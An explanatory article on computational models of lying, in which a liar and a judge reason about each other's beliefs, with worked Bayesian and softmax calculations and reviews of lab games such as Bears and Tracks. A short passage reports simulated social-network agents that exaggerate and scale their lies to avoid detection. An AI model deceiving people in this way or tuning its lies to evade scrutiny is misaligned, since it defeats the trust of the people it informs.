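# Modelling a liar who reasons about what a judge knows and infers

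## The game between a liar and a judge

Cognitive scientists have built computer models of lying in which two agents reason about each other. One agent, called the liar even when it tells the truth, knows some fact (the state) and makes a true or false report about it. The other, the judge, hears the report and decides whether to accept it or check it. The liar chooses a report by simulating how the judge will respond to it, and the judge evaluates the report by simulating what the liar would have said had the state been different. Papers also call the liar the sender, speaker or suspect, and the judge the receiver, detector or detective.

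Earlier research mostly studied one side at a time. Studies of lie detection looked at faces and pauses, which turned out to be weak cues, and studies of lying mostly used settings in which nobody could catch the liar. Oey, Schachner and Vul (2022), in *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents*, argue that this research left out what shapes a lie. A bigger lie gains the liar more if the judge believes it, but it is harder to believe. The judge wants to catch lies without accusing honest people. Both problems require theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and desires to others and to use these in reasoning.

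### What counts as a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives four conditions for the traditional definition of lying: the liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. An honest mistake is therefore not a lie, but a lie that the listener sees through is still a lie. A true statement can also be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards ask a prisoner where his comrade is hiding, and he names the cemetery, though he believes the man is with his cousins. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. The prisoner lied under the traditional definition because he believed his statement was false and intended the guards to believe it.

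Unlike lying, deceiving someone requires causing a false belief, but it doesn't require a false statement, or any statement at all. In Kant's example, a man packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. In another example, Mary had a date last night with her former boyfriend Valentino. When her current boyfriend asks whether she has seen Valentino this week, she tries to mislead him without lying by answering, truthfully, that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks.

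Several philosophers now reject the fourth condition, as Fallis (2010) notes in *Lying and Deception*. Thomas Carson's counterexample is a guilty student who tells the dean that he did not cheat. The student doesn't care whether the dean believes him, because he knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. The models mostly avoid this dispute because their liar profits when the judge accepts a report, and their judge tends to accept what is probably true, so wanting acceptance is much the same as wanting belief. Modelling the student and the dean would require different payoffs. The models also give the liar full knowledge of the state, so the liar knows that every false report is false, which rules out cases like Sartre's prisoner.

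*Did you lie?* (2026), a test of lie detectors for AI assistants, similarly counts a statement as a lie if the assistant believes it is false when making it. This definition doesn't mention intent. It excludes factual errors and evasive answers, but it can include a statement that happens to be true.

### The contractor and the judge

An invented example, with numbers chosen for convenience, illustrates the arithmetic. A contractor knows whether a building has a fault. The judge knows only that buildings of this kind have one with probability 0.3. The contractor reports either "fault" or "no fault". The contractor always reports "no fault" when there is none, so the only decision is what to report when there is one. The judge then either accepts the report or checks it, and a check reveals the truth.

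| State and report | Judge accepts | Judge checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, report "fault" | contractor 0, judge 1 | contractor 0, judge −1 |
| Fault, report "no fault" | contractor 1, judge −1 | contractor −1, judge 1 |
| No fault, report "no fault" | judge 1 | judge −1 |

The last row has no payoff for the contractor because the contractor has nothing to decide there. The judge's −1 for checking a true report represents a wasted inspection or the embarrassment of a false accusation.

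The nearest published game is in *Reasoning about knowledge in lie production* (Tan, Jara-Ettinger and Berke, 2024). Participants play an oil company that wants to build a pipeline and has a motive to under-report the number of bear dens on the land. A surveyor accepts the company's report or investigates it, and an investigation always uncovers the truth. *Designing good deception* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2019) uses a similar game, in which a player draws ten marbles and tells an opponent how many are red. The player gains the reported number of points if the opponent accepts the report, and loses that many if the opponent challenges a false report. Unlike the contractor, who can decide only whether to lie, the marble player also decides how big a lie to tell.

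### Beliefs and how a report changes them

A belief in these models is a probability distribution: a list of the possible states with a number for each, the numbers adding up to one. Before any report, the judge's belief is 0.3 for a fault and 0.7 for no fault. Bayes' rule, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science places at the heart of Bayesian models of cognition, gives the revision. Take the prior probability of each state, multiply it by the probability of hearing this report in that state, and divide by the total so that the results again add up to one. For the report "no fault":

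P(no fault | "no fault") = (0.7 × 1) / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × q)

Here q is the probability that a contractor with a fault denies it. The result is the report's believability, the probability the judge gives to its being true. If the judge supposes that q is 0.5, believability is 0.7 / 0.85, or 0.824. If the judge supposes that the contractor denies every fault, believability falls to 0.7, the probability the judge started with, because a report that is the same whether or not there is a fault carries no information.

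So to decide how far to trust the report, the judge needs to know q, a fact about the contractor, as well as facts about buildings. Tan and colleagues leave this step out of their model. They compute a report's believability from what the judge has seen of the land, without accounting for how often an oil company would lie, and set the chance that the judge accepts the report equal to that believability.

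### Choosing with some noise

Utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. In the example, it is the payoff in the table. The expected utility of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability. If the contractor thinks the judge will accept "no fault" with probability a, denying a fault has an expected utility of a × 1 + (1 − a) × (−1), which is 2a − 1. Admitting the fault has a utility of 0. At a = 0.75, denying has an expected utility of 0.5, so it is the better option.

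An ideal calculator would then deny the fault every time. Real people are less consistent, and the models allow for this with softmax choice, also known as the Luce choice rule. An agent chooses each option A with probability

P(A) = exp(β × EU(A)) / Σ exp(β × EU(A′))

where EU is expected utility and the sum runs over all the options A′. The exponential is there because utilities can be negative and probabilities cannot. The constant β is the inverse temperature. At zero the agent picks at random, and as β grows the agent settles on the best option more and more reliably. Tan and colleagues fitted it to their participants' answers, so that it captured how random those answers were.

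The contractor and the judge both have an inverse temperature of 2. Denial is worth 0.5 to the contractor and admission is worth 0, so the contractor denies the fault with probability exp(1) / (exp(1) + exp(0)), or 0.73. At an inverse temperature of 10, the probability would be 0.99. The judge chooses in the same way. When believability is 0.824, accepting is worth 0.824 − 0.176, about 0.65, and checking is worth −0.65, so the judge accepts with probability 0.93.

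### Why one model of the world is not enough

These two calculations are inconsistent. The contractor assumed that the judge accepts 75% of the time, when the judge accepts 93% of the time, and the judge assumed that the contractor denies half of all faults, when the contractor denies 73%. Each assumed a number that the other's reasoning determines. To do better, the contractor has to work out what the judge will believe on hearing "no fault". That depends on what the judge expects contractors to do, so the liar's model of the judge has to include the judge's model of the liar.

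Psychologists sort such beliefs by order. The judge's belief that the building is probably sound is first-order because it is about the world. The contractor's belief about the judge's confidence is second-order because it is about someone else's belief. An old joke depends on this difference. Pavel, on a train from Moscow, tells Trofim that he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar because Pavel said Pinsk only to make Trofim think he was going to Minsk, when Trofim knows he is going to Pinsk. Children struggle to reason about false beliefs and second-order beliefs. Oey and colleagues report in their 2019 paper that children get better at telling and detecting lies as their theory of mind develops. According to work cited by Tan and colleagues, training children's theory of mind makes them lie more.

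A common tool for reasoning under uncertainty is the Bayesian network, a diagram with a node for each uncertain quantity and arrows showing which quantities influence which. A judge who already has a value for q needs only two nodes, state and report. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* that a single network can represent what Alice thinks but not what Alice thinks Bob thinks. The contractor's choice depends on what the judge will infer, so a model of the contractor has to run the judge's inference first, inside the contractor's.

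A probabilistic program can do this. Such a program makes random choices and can compute their distribution given an observation. It first picks a state, with a 0.3 chance of a fault, and then a report. Next it conditions, keeping only the runs that match what the judge heard, and answers a query about those runs. Out of 1,000 imagined buildings, 700 have no fault and 300 do, so if contractors deny half the faults, 850 reports say "no fault". Of these, 700 are true, which is the same 0.824 that Bayes' rule gave. The chapter *Conditioning* in the online textbook *Probabilistic Models of Cognition* describes conditioning as reasoning backward from an outcome to what produced it. A query can also contain another query, and the textbook's chapter *Inference about inference* uses such nested queries to represent one agent reasoning about another who is also reasoning.

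Someone who has told many lies could reuse the ones that worked, without modelling the judge's mind. In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) grant that habits and learned correlations cover much of daily life, but argue that they fail when the situation is new. In one of the paper's examples, Grace wants Harold to find the Lebanese food truck in the south lot without tipping off their officemate Luke. She announces that there are free t-shirts in the south lot. Both men will believe her, but only Harold wants a t-shirt, so only Harold will go and find the truck. Past conversations are unlikely to suggest that plan. Grace finds it by using a causal model of both men's minds to predict what each would do if she gave him a certain belief.

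In the 2022 paper, Oey and colleagues present the case against their own proposal. Lying already takes mental effort, and simulating another mind takes more. People detect lies at close to chance, so a liar who assumes the judge guesses at random may lose little by it. And since liars seldom know how a judge's beliefs differ from their own, assuming the judge shares their beliefs may work as well as any other guess. These are reasons to expect that people take shortcuts at least some of the time. Finding out how often they do requires experiments in which the shortcut and the full simulation predict different lies.

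### Where the models come from

The psychological side goes back to 1978, when Premack and Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. In 2009, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum modelled part of that ability as a Bayesian calculation, in which an observer infers an agent's goals from its actions by assuming that it acts more or less rationally. Frank and Goodman did something similar for language in 2012, with a speaker and a listener who reason about each other and both want the message to be understood. Models of lying use the same approach but give the two parties opposed goals. Oey and colleagues note that when two parties simulate each other's reasoning, the process converges if they share a goal but may cycle if their goals are opposed.

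Economists had been studying the same situation in what they call signalling games, in which one player knows something and sends a message, and the other acts on the message without knowing what the first player knows. The standard way to solve such a game is to find an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would gain by changing alone. If the contractor and the judge always take the best option, then in equilibrium the contractor denies every fault and the judge accepts every denial, because even then 70 per cent of the denials are true. The recursive models replace the equilibrium with agents who think a limited number of steps ahead and sometimes choose badly, which makes them more like the people whose lies the models are supposed to predict.

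## How the judge infers and the liar chooses

The judge's decision and the contractor's depend on each other, so one of them has to start from a guess. In the first turn of the reasoning, the judge guesses a lying policy, which gives the probability of each report in each state, and uses it to decide how far to trust what the contractor says. The contractor then predicts that decision and chooses a report.

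### The judge's inference

Call the state s and the report r. The judge has a prior P(s) and an assumed lying policy P_L(r | s). After hearing r, the judge gives each state the probability

P(s | r) = P(s) × P_L(r | s) / Σ P(s′) × P_L(r | s′)

where the sum runs over all states s′. Adding up P(s | r) over the states in which r would be untrue gives the probability that the report is false. The judge then works out the expected utility of each action a, which is either accepting or checking:

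EU_J(a | r) = Σ P(s | r) × U_J(a, r, s)

Here the sum runs over states, and U_J is the judge's payoff. Softmax turns the two expected utilities into a probability of checking.

If the judge again supposes that the contractor denies half of all faults, believability is 0.824, and "no fault" is false with probability 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.85 = 0.176. Accepting the report is worth 0.647 and checking it is worth −0.647, so at an inverse temperature of 2 the judge checks with probability

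exp(−1.294) / (exp(−1.294) + exp(1.294)) = 0.274 / 3.922 = 0.070

A judge who always took the better option would never check this report. Such a judge checks only when the probability of a lie exceeds D / (D + F), where D is what the judge loses by checking a true report instead of accepting it, and F is what the judge loses by accepting a false report instead of checking it. In the example both losses are 2, so the threshold is 0.5, well above the 0.176 probability that this report is a lie. The 7 per cent chance of checking therefore comes entirely from the noise in the judge's choice.

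### The liar's choice

The liar knows the state and needs only the judge's response to each possible report. The expected utility of reporting r in state s is

EU_L(r | s) = Σ P_J(a | r) × U_L(a, r, s)

where P_J(a | r) is the probability that the judge takes action a after hearing r, and the sum runs over the judge's actions. For a contractor with a fault, saying "no fault" is worth 0.930 × 1 + 0.070 × (−1) = 0.860, and admitting the fault is worth 0. The contractor therefore lies with probability

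exp(1.720) / (exp(1.720) + exp(0)) = 5.587 / 6.587 = 0.848

The judge assumed that the liar lies 50 per cent of the time, and the liar's best response, with noise included, is to lie 85 per cent of the time. A judge who foresaw this would check more often, which would start further rounds of the recursion.

The liar's formula does not require the judge's checking rate to come from simulation. Oey and colleagues (2019) also model an "oracle", a player that already knows exactly how its opponent behaves. Its lies follow much the same pattern as those of a player who has to derive the opponent's behaviour from first principles. This similarity suggests that full simulation is a good strategy, but it also means that a successful liar may have learned from practice instead of simulating the judge.

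Tan and colleagues use a shortcut that skips the lying policy. With it, the contractor would expect acceptance at the prior rate of 70 per cent, value a lie at 0.4, and lie with probability 0.69. Tan and colleagues do not specify their surveyor's payoffs, but suggest adjusting the acceptance rate by hand where payoffs matter, for instance by adding 0.1 if investigations are expensive. The two-step calculation produces that adjustment from the judge's payoffs.

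### Changing one input at a time

The table recomputes the first turn after a single change, with the judge still assuming that half of all faults go unadmitted.

| Change | Chance "no fault" is false | Judge checks | Value of lying | Contractor lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.176 | 0.070 | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| 10% of buildings have a fault | 0.053 | 0.027 | 0.946 | 0.869 |
| 50% of buildings have a fault | 0.333 | 0.209 | 0.583 | 0.762 |
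| 80% of buildings have a fault | 0.667 | 0.791 | −0.583 | 0.238 |
| Contractor loses 5 when caught | 0.176 | 0.070 | 0.581 | 0.762 |
| Judge loses 5 by accepting a lie | 0.176 | 0.236 | 0.529 | 0.742 |
| Inverse temperature 1 for both | 0.176 | 0.215 | 0.570 | 0.639 |
| Inverse temperature 5 for both | 0.176 | 0.002 | 0.997 | 0.993 |

The prior changes every column. When faults are more common, a denial is harder to believe, the judge checks more, and the contractor admits more. A lie and an admission are worth the same to the contractor when two thirds of buildings have a fault. At that rate, a denial is as likely to be false as true, and the judge checks half the time.

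A heavier penalty for the contractor changes only the last two columns. The judge's suspicion does not change because the judge starts from a fixed guess about lying and has not yet considered how the penalty would affect it. The deterrent is also weak because the judge so rarely checks, and the penalty would have to reach about 13 before lying stopped being worthwhile. The effect runs in the same direction in economic models. In *Truth and Deception* (2026), a higher cost of lying leads the sender to bias its report less in equilibrium, although the cost there applies to every lie, not only to those that are caught.

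Increasing the judge's loss from accepting a lie reduces lying more than the fivefold penalty does, even though the contractor loses only 1 when caught. If the judge loses 5 by accepting a lie, F rises from 2 to 6 and the threshold for checking falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A 0.176 chance of a lie is still below the threshold, but it is now close enough that the judge checks nearly a quarter of the time.

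As the inverse temperature rises for both agents, the judge settles on accepting and the contractor on lying. If only the judge becomes noisier, with an inverse temperature of 1, the contractor lies 76 per cent of the time instead of 85. A noisier judge is harder to exploit here because it more often checks reports that were worth accepting. If 80 per cent of buildings had faults, it would more often accept reports that were worth checking, and the contractor would gain. The inverse temperature is meaningful only relative to the payoffs, since doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling the inverse temperature.

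### Bigger lies and smaller ones

In the marble game, where the liar also chooses the size of the lie, let k be the number of red marbles drawn and k′ the number reported. In their 2019 paper, Oey and colleagues write the judge's side as

EV_J(BS | k′) = Σ u_J(BS; k′, T) × P(T | k′)

BS is 1 if the judge challenges the report and 0 if the judge accepts it. T is 1 if the report is true and 0 if it is false, and the sum runs over both. The probability that the report is true is

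P(T = 1 | k′) = Σ P(k) × P_L(k′ | k) × P(k = k′ | k, k′) / Σ P(k) × P_L(k′ | k)

Both sums run over the possible draws k. The last factor in the numerator is 1 when the draw matches the report and 0 otherwise, so the numerator keeps only honest reports of k′. The prior P(k) is binomial: it gives the chance of k red marbles in ten draws from a box with a known proportion of red. The liar's side is

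EV_L(k′ | k) = Σ u_L(k′ | BS, k′ = k) × P_J(BS | k′)

with the sum over the judge's two responses and a payoff that depends on whether the report matches the draw. Both players then choose by softmax. These are the contractor's formulas with numbers in place of "fault" and "no fault". The 2022 paper condenses the judge's side into one line, in which the expected value of a challenge is proportional to Σ U_J(BS; k′, k) × P_L(k′ | k) × P(k). That line leaves out the division by the overall probability of the report. The earlier paper includes it, and softmax needs it, because softmax responds to the size of the gap between two options as well as to which is larger.

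The payoffs make this a game about the size of a lie. In the version that Oey and colleagues used in 2022, an accepted report gives the liar k′ points and the judge 10 − k′. A caught lie costs the liar 5 and gives the judge 5. If the judge challenges a true report, both players score as if the judge had accepted it, except that the judge pays a penalty of 5. Participants had instructions to win by as many points as possible, so the quantity that matters is the difference between the two scores. A lie leaves the liar ahead by 2k′ − 10 if the judge accepts it and behind by 10 if the judge challenges it. With x as the probability of a challenge, the lie is worth

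2 × k′ × (1 − x) − 10

So the best lie maximizes the number reported multiplied by the chance that the judge accepts it. A higher number gains the liar more if accepted, but it is less plausible.

Under the same payoffs, a challenge is worthwhile for the judge when the probability of a lie exceeds 5 / (5 + 2k′). The threshold is 0.71 for a report of one red marble, 0.33 for five and 0.2 for ten. The judge therefore has more reason to challenge a big report, both because it is less likely to be true and because the judge loses more by accepting it if it is false.

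In an illustrative first turn, half the marbles in the box are red. The judge assumes that liars tell the truth half the time and otherwise pick at random among the numbers above the true one. Both players have an inverse temperature of 0.5, which is lower than the contractor's because the payoffs are larger.

| Reported red marbles | Chance the report is false | Judge challenges | Reported number × chance of acceptance |
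|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 3.45 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 3.73 |
| 6 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 2.39 |
| 7 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The best lie is 5, but whether to tell it depends on the draw. On the scale of the last column, an honest report of k is worth k plus 2.5 times the chance that the judge wrongly challenges it. A liar who drew 3 red marbles gets 3.25 by reporting 3 and 3.73 by reporting 5, so the lie is better. A liar who drew 4 gets 4.34 by telling the truth, so should do that. In the full recursion in the 2019 paper, liars likewise report about 5 after low draws and report higher draws honestly. By the same calculation as above, the best lie is 3 if the box is 20 per cent red and 7 if it is 80 per cent red.

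A liar who thinks that the judge challenges every report equally often will expect every number to have the same chance of acceptance. The product is then largest at ten, so the liar should claim ten every time. A liar who adjusts the lie to the contents of the box is therefore treating the judge as someone who knows what is in it, and experimenters can test for this.

The trade-off exists only under some payoffs. Oey and colleagues give the example of a student one point short of a pass. Adding one point turns no credit into full credit, so the smallest lie is also the most valuable. A judge who knew the pass mark should be most suspicious of scores just above it, which are otherwise unremarkable. The payoffs also affect whether a judge who suspects a lie should challenge it. In the first version of the marble game, a liar who was caught lost k′ points and the judge gained k′, and a challenge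 was worthwhile only if the probability of a lie exceeded 2.5 / k′. For reports of two or fewer, this threshold is above 1, so the judge did better to accept the report even when certain that it was false. Oey and colleagues noticed the problem and changed the payoffs for their second experiment.

A liar can also keep a lie to a sensible size without simulating the judge. The agents in *Mass Manipulation in Simulated Social Networks* (2026) exaggerate in their own favour, but to avoid detection they track how much the opinions around them vary and scale their lies to match. Such an agent would tell bigger lies where honest opinion varied more, much as a liar who simulated the judge would, but without representing anyone's suspicion.

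### Why motive matters as well as plausibility

A judge could ignore the lying policy and challenge any improbable report. In the 2019 paper, Oey and colleagues describe such a judge as running a two-tailed significance test. With a half-red box, a report of one red marble is as unlikely as a report of nine, so this judge challenges both, and a graph of challenges against reported numbers is U-shaped. But a liar who scores for red marbles has no reason to invent a report of one. A judge who takes this into account accepts low reports and challenges more often as the number rises, so the graph is S-shaped. If the liar scores for blue marbles instead, the low reports are the suspicious ones, although the probabilities have not changed.

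Motive enters the formula through P_L(r | s), the chance of hearing the report in a state where it is false. A neutral surveyor, unlike the contractor, is wrong about one in ten sound buildings and one in ten faulty ones. The surveyor's "no fault" is false with probability 0.03 / 0.66, or 0.05, and the surveyor's "fault" is false with probability 0.07 / 0.34, or 0.21. The less likely statement is less credible, as common sense suggests. The order reverses for the contractor, whose "no fault" is false with probability 0.176 and whose "fault" is never false. This happens even though most buildings are sound, because the contractor has a motive to lie only when there is a fault to hide.

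The same reasoning applies to speakers who cannot lie. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, model a speaker whose utility combines accuracy with a weight on persuading the listener of a chosen conclusion. With a weight of zero, the speaker only tries to inform. With a positive weight, a listener who knows the speaker's aim can infer something from the absence of stronger evidence. They tested this with five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant who wanted the judge to decide that the average was above five inches, or below it, could reveal one stick. Some judges saw a six-inch stick from a contestant arguing for "longer", and others saw a four-inch stick from one arguing for "shorter". Taken at face value, either stick slightly favours the contestant. It counted against the contestant only among participants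 who expected contestants to show their strongest stick. Of 723 participants, 485 had said beforehand that they expected this, and their belief in the contestant's conclusion fell to 34.7, where 50 was neutral. Belief among the other 238 stayed at 50.1.

Knowing a speaker's motive can help a judge more than watching the speaker. In an experiment in *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), judges who saw the speaker's behaviour and also learned about their incentives told lies from truths almost perfectly. The researchers had designed the incentive to predict lying, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to the accuracy judges could expect elsewhere, where people with a motive to lie often stay honest.

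### Statements against interest

The contractor's "fault" is a statement against the speaker's own interest, which courts and children both treat as credible. United States evidence law makes a hearsay exception for such statements when the person who made them cannot testify. The exception covers a statement that a reasonable person "would have made only if the person believed it to be true" (quoted in Tenth Circuit, 2015). In the judge's formula, that condition makes P_L(r | s) close to zero wherever r is false, so the posterior puts nearly all its weight on states where r is true, even if their prior probability is small. In *The Development of Cynicism*, children from kindergarten to fourth grade heard stories whose characters made claims for or against their own interests. The older children discounted the self-serving claims and accepted the claims against interest.

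This credibility depends on honest mistakes being rare. Suppose that 5 per cent of contractors with a sound building say "fault" out of confusion. Those mistakes account for 0.035 of all buildings, against 0.15 for true admissions, so "fault" is true with probability 0.81. "No fault" is true with probability 0.82, so an admission is no more credible than a denial. The judge also has to be right about the contractor's interest. A contractor who will be paid for the repair gains from reporting a fault, so the report is not against interest.

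A liar acts on their interest as they see it, which depends on how they expect the judge to react. Jawer, Nielsen and Weizsäcker (2024), in *Attempting to detect a lie*, tested whether judges take this into account. A sender knew which of two equally likely payoff tables applied and told a receiver that it was A or B. The receiver won 12 euros by choosing the option that matched the true table and 4 euros otherwise, and the sender won 12 when the receiver chose wrongly. A receiver who thinks that the sender expects trust should therefore expect a lie and distrust the message. Receivers did act on their beliefs about whether the message was true, but those who thought that the sender expected trust were more likely to trust. The correlation was about 0.2, whereas the reasoning requires a negative one. These receivers were also wrong about the senders, since senders who expected trust lied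 far more often than the rest. The receivers were playing the game once, without experience. Among participants who had already played as the sender, the correlation was only 0.05.

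## What the liar assumes the judge knows and wants

So far the contractor has known exactly what the judge knows about the building, which is only how common faults are. Liars rarely know this much about a judge. Tan and colleagues imagine someone who forgot to buy the soda their partner likes and is looking for an excuse. The liar could say the shop had run out or was closed, but the partner may have been there recently or may know its hours. The partner is the judge here, and whatever the partner knows that the liar doesn't is the judge's private knowledge. An excuse made without considering it can fail at once.

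### Averaging over what the judge may know

Suppose that when a building has a fault, there is a 0.4 chance that the judge has already seen proof of it, such as a tenant's photograph. When there is no fault, no such proof exists. A contractor with a fault to hide does not know whether the judge has seen proof.

The contractor can still list the possibilities, give each a probability, predict the judge's response under each, and average. With k for what the judge privately knows, the value of a report becomes

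EU_L(r | s) = Σ P(k | s) × Σ P_J(a | r, k) × U_L(a, r, s)

The outer sum runs over the possible contents of k, and the inner sum runs over the judge's actions. The term P(k | s) is the liar's inference about what the judge knows, given what the liar knows.

A judge who has the photograph gives "no fault" a believability of zero. Accepting is then worth −1 and checking is worth 1, so at an inverse temperature of 2 the judge accepts with probability 0.018, only because the judge's choice is noisy.

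A judge without the photograph is slightly more trusting than before, because a photograph would have exposed some of the faulty buildings. Of 1,000 buildings, 300 have a fault, and the judge has proof for 120 of them. That leaves 180 faulty buildings and 700 sound ones. If half the contractors with faults deny them, as the judge supposes, 90 denials are false and 700 are true. A denial is then false with probability 90 / 790, or 0.114, and the judge accepts it with probability 0.956.

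The contractor's overall chance of acceptance is

0.4 × 0.018 + 0.6 × 0.956 = 0.581

so lying is worth 2 × 0.581 − 1 = 0.162, and the contractor lies with probability

exp(0.324) / (exp(0.324) + exp(0)) = 1.383 / 2.383 = 0.580

Without the risk of a photograph, the probability was 0.848. If the judge drew no inference from the absence of a photograph, he or she would accept 93 per cent of denials instead of 96, and the contractor would lie 56 per cent of the time, so the figure is about 0.57 either way.

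| Chance that the judge has proof of a fault | Judge without proof checks | Overall chance of acceptance | Value of lying | Contractor lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.070 | 0.930 | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.759 | 0.518 | 0.738 |
| 0.4 | 0.044 | 0.581 | 0.162 | 0.580 |
| 0.6 | 0.033 | 0.397 | −0.205 | 0.399 |
| 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.209 | −0.581 | 0.238 |

Lying and admitting are worth the same when the chance of proof is about 0.49. The second column falls because a judge who would probably have heard about a fault takes silence as a good sign. Better information therefore makes the judge harder to fool on average, but easier to fool when none arrives.

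The contractor has to average the possible judges' responses, not their beliefs. One possible judge gives a denial a believability of zero and the other gives it 0.886. Without noise, the first rejects every denial and the second accepts every denial, so the contractor gets away with 60 per cent of lies and the value of lying is 0.2. Averaging the beliefs first gives a believability of 0.6 × 0.886, or 0.532, which neither judge holds. A judge who did hold it and always took the better option would accept every denial, so this method would wrongly put the value of lying at 1.

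If the contractor can also see whether the judge has the photograph, that fact is shared knowledge, and the contractor lies 86 per cent of the time when the judge has no proof and 13 per cent when the judge does. The overall rate is 57 per cent, almost the same as before, but the contractor now hides half of all faults instead of a third, and the judge catches a lie in 7 per cent of cases instead of 24. The overall rate of lying is therefore a poor guide to what a liar takes into account. An experiment has to vary what the two sides can see and measure how often people lie in each situation.

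### Bears and Tracks

Tan and colleagues designed such an experiment, a game called Bears and Tracks. An oil company wants to build a pipeline in a park with three sections. A surveyor inspects one section alone, the company inspects another alone, and they inspect the third together. The company then reports zero, one or two bear dens in its own section. It wins if the surveyor does not catch it lying and the dens it reports, plus those in the other two sections, total fewer than two.

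Bears sometimes leave tracks, which can turn up in any section. A track proves there is a den somewhere in the park, but a den does not always produce tracks. Tracks therefore give each side some evidence about land it has not seen.

In one scenario, the shared section contains a track and no den, and the company has found one den in its own section. If the surveyor's section has no den, the company wins by truthfully reporting one. A report of zero would leave the track unexplained, so the surveyor would know it was false. If the surveyor's section has one den, the truthful report brings the total to two and loses, while a report of zero wins if the surveyor believes it. If the surveyor's section has two dens, the company loses whatever it reports. Reporting two dens never wins in any of these cases. If the company puts the chances of the three cases at 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and thinks a surveyor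 who had found one den would believe a report of zero with probability 0.6, then telling the truth wins with probability 0.7 and reporting zero wins with probability 0.15 (0.25 × 0.6).

The model does this calculation for every possible report r. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the contents of the surveyor's, shared and company's sections, including both dens and tracks. Let x₁ and x₂ be the numbers of dens in the first two, and X₃ the number in the company's section. For given contents of the surveyor's section, the expected value of a report is

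EV(r | s₁) = P(X₃ = r | s₁, s₂) × [x₁ + x₂ + r < 2] if r is false

EV(r | s₁) = [x₁ + x₂ + r < 2] if r is true

The square bracket is 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A true report needs no believability term, because an investigation would only confirm it. The company does not know s₁, so it averages:

EV(r) = Σ EV(r | s₁) × P(s₁ | s₂, s₃)

The sum runs over everything the surveyor's section might contain. The model multiplies believability by reward inside the sum because both depend on the same unseen land. In the scenario above, a den in the surveyor's section makes the lie believable because it explains the track, and useful because it spoils the truthful report.

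The company needs prior beliefs about dens and tracks to work out P(s₁ | s₂, s₃). In the model, the number of dens in each section follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. The number of tracks in each section follows another, whose rate is a constant times the number of dens in the whole park. Both distributions are cut off at two. The model approximates the company's inference with Metropolis-Hastings sampling, which moves at random among the possible contents of the surveyor's section and visits the likelier ones more often. The cut-offs leave only nine possible contents, so a direct sum would also be practical.

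### Testing the model by removing parts of it

Tan and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler versions. The "shared knowledge only" version drops the surveyor's section, so the company treats the surveyor as knowing only what both of them saw. The "pathological liar" version drops the penalty for lying, a fixed amount that the full model subtracts from the value of any false report. The third drops both.

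One hundred American participants played the company in 32 scenarios. Another seven were excluded because they reported paying less than 90 per cent attention. The instructions strongly encouraged participants to lie to get the pipeline built. In six scenarios, the shared section already held two dens, so they could not win. In another six, an early version of the full model predicted that reporting zero was the best choice. The other 20 covered the range of this early version's predictions for how much the value of reporting zero would differ from that of reporting one.

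Each model predicted the proportion of participants who gave each of the three answers in each scenario, or 96 proportions in all. Tan and colleagues fitted each model's constants separately to maximize its correlation with those proportions.

| Model | Den rate | Track rate | Cost of lying | Softmax constant | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Shared knowledge only | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
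| Pathological liar | 0.8 | 1.0 | none | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Shared knowledge only, pathological liar | 1.7 | 0.9 | none | 1.0 | 0.77 |

Tan and colleagues call the softmax constant an inverse temperature, but the fitted values make sense only as temperatures, which divide the expected values. If the full model's fitted value of 0.25 were an inverse temperature, it would multiply expected values that lie between −0.34 and 1, and no answer could have a probability above about 0.41. The model's predictions go far higher. In the notation used for the contractor, its inverse temperature is 1/0.25, or 4.

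The full model beats the shared-knowledge version by 0.03, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.05. Both have the same number of constants, so extra freedom in the fitting does not explain the lead. Still, the shared-knowledge version, which ignores the surveyor's private knowledge, predicts the group's answers almost as well.

The two versions differ most when the shared section has no dens and the company has found one. Without the surveyor's section, a truthful report brings the total to one, so it is certain to win and a lie can only leave the company worse off. The shared-knowledge version therefore predicts that people will report one den. But many participants reported zero, which makes sense if they worried that the surveyor had found another den.

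The results for individuals favour the full model more clearly. For each participant, Tan and colleagues computed a Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to that person's answers. The full model did better for 80 of the 100 participants, and the shared-knowledge version did better for the other 20. This count is a better guide to a typical participant than the average Bayes factor they also report, 2.8 × 10²⁴, because one person with a Bayes factor of e⁶¹ would be enough to produce that average. The 20 exceptions may be people who take the shortcut of considering only what they know the other side has seen.

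### The cost of lying

In the six scenarios that nobody could win, all three answers have the same expected value, so a liar with no penalty for lying should pick one at random. Most participants told the truth. They also showed no preference for smaller lies. When there were two dens, they were no more likely to report one than zero, so the model subtracts the same amount for every lie.

The fitted cost is 0.34, where winning is worth 1 and losing 0. A lie therefore has to raise the chance of winning by 34 percentage points to be as attractive as the truth. If the contractor had the same cost, the value of denying the fault would fall from 0.162 to −0.178, and the probability of lying from 0.58 to 0.41. This cost applies whatever the judge does, so unlike a penalty for being caught, it discourages even a lie that is certain to succeed.

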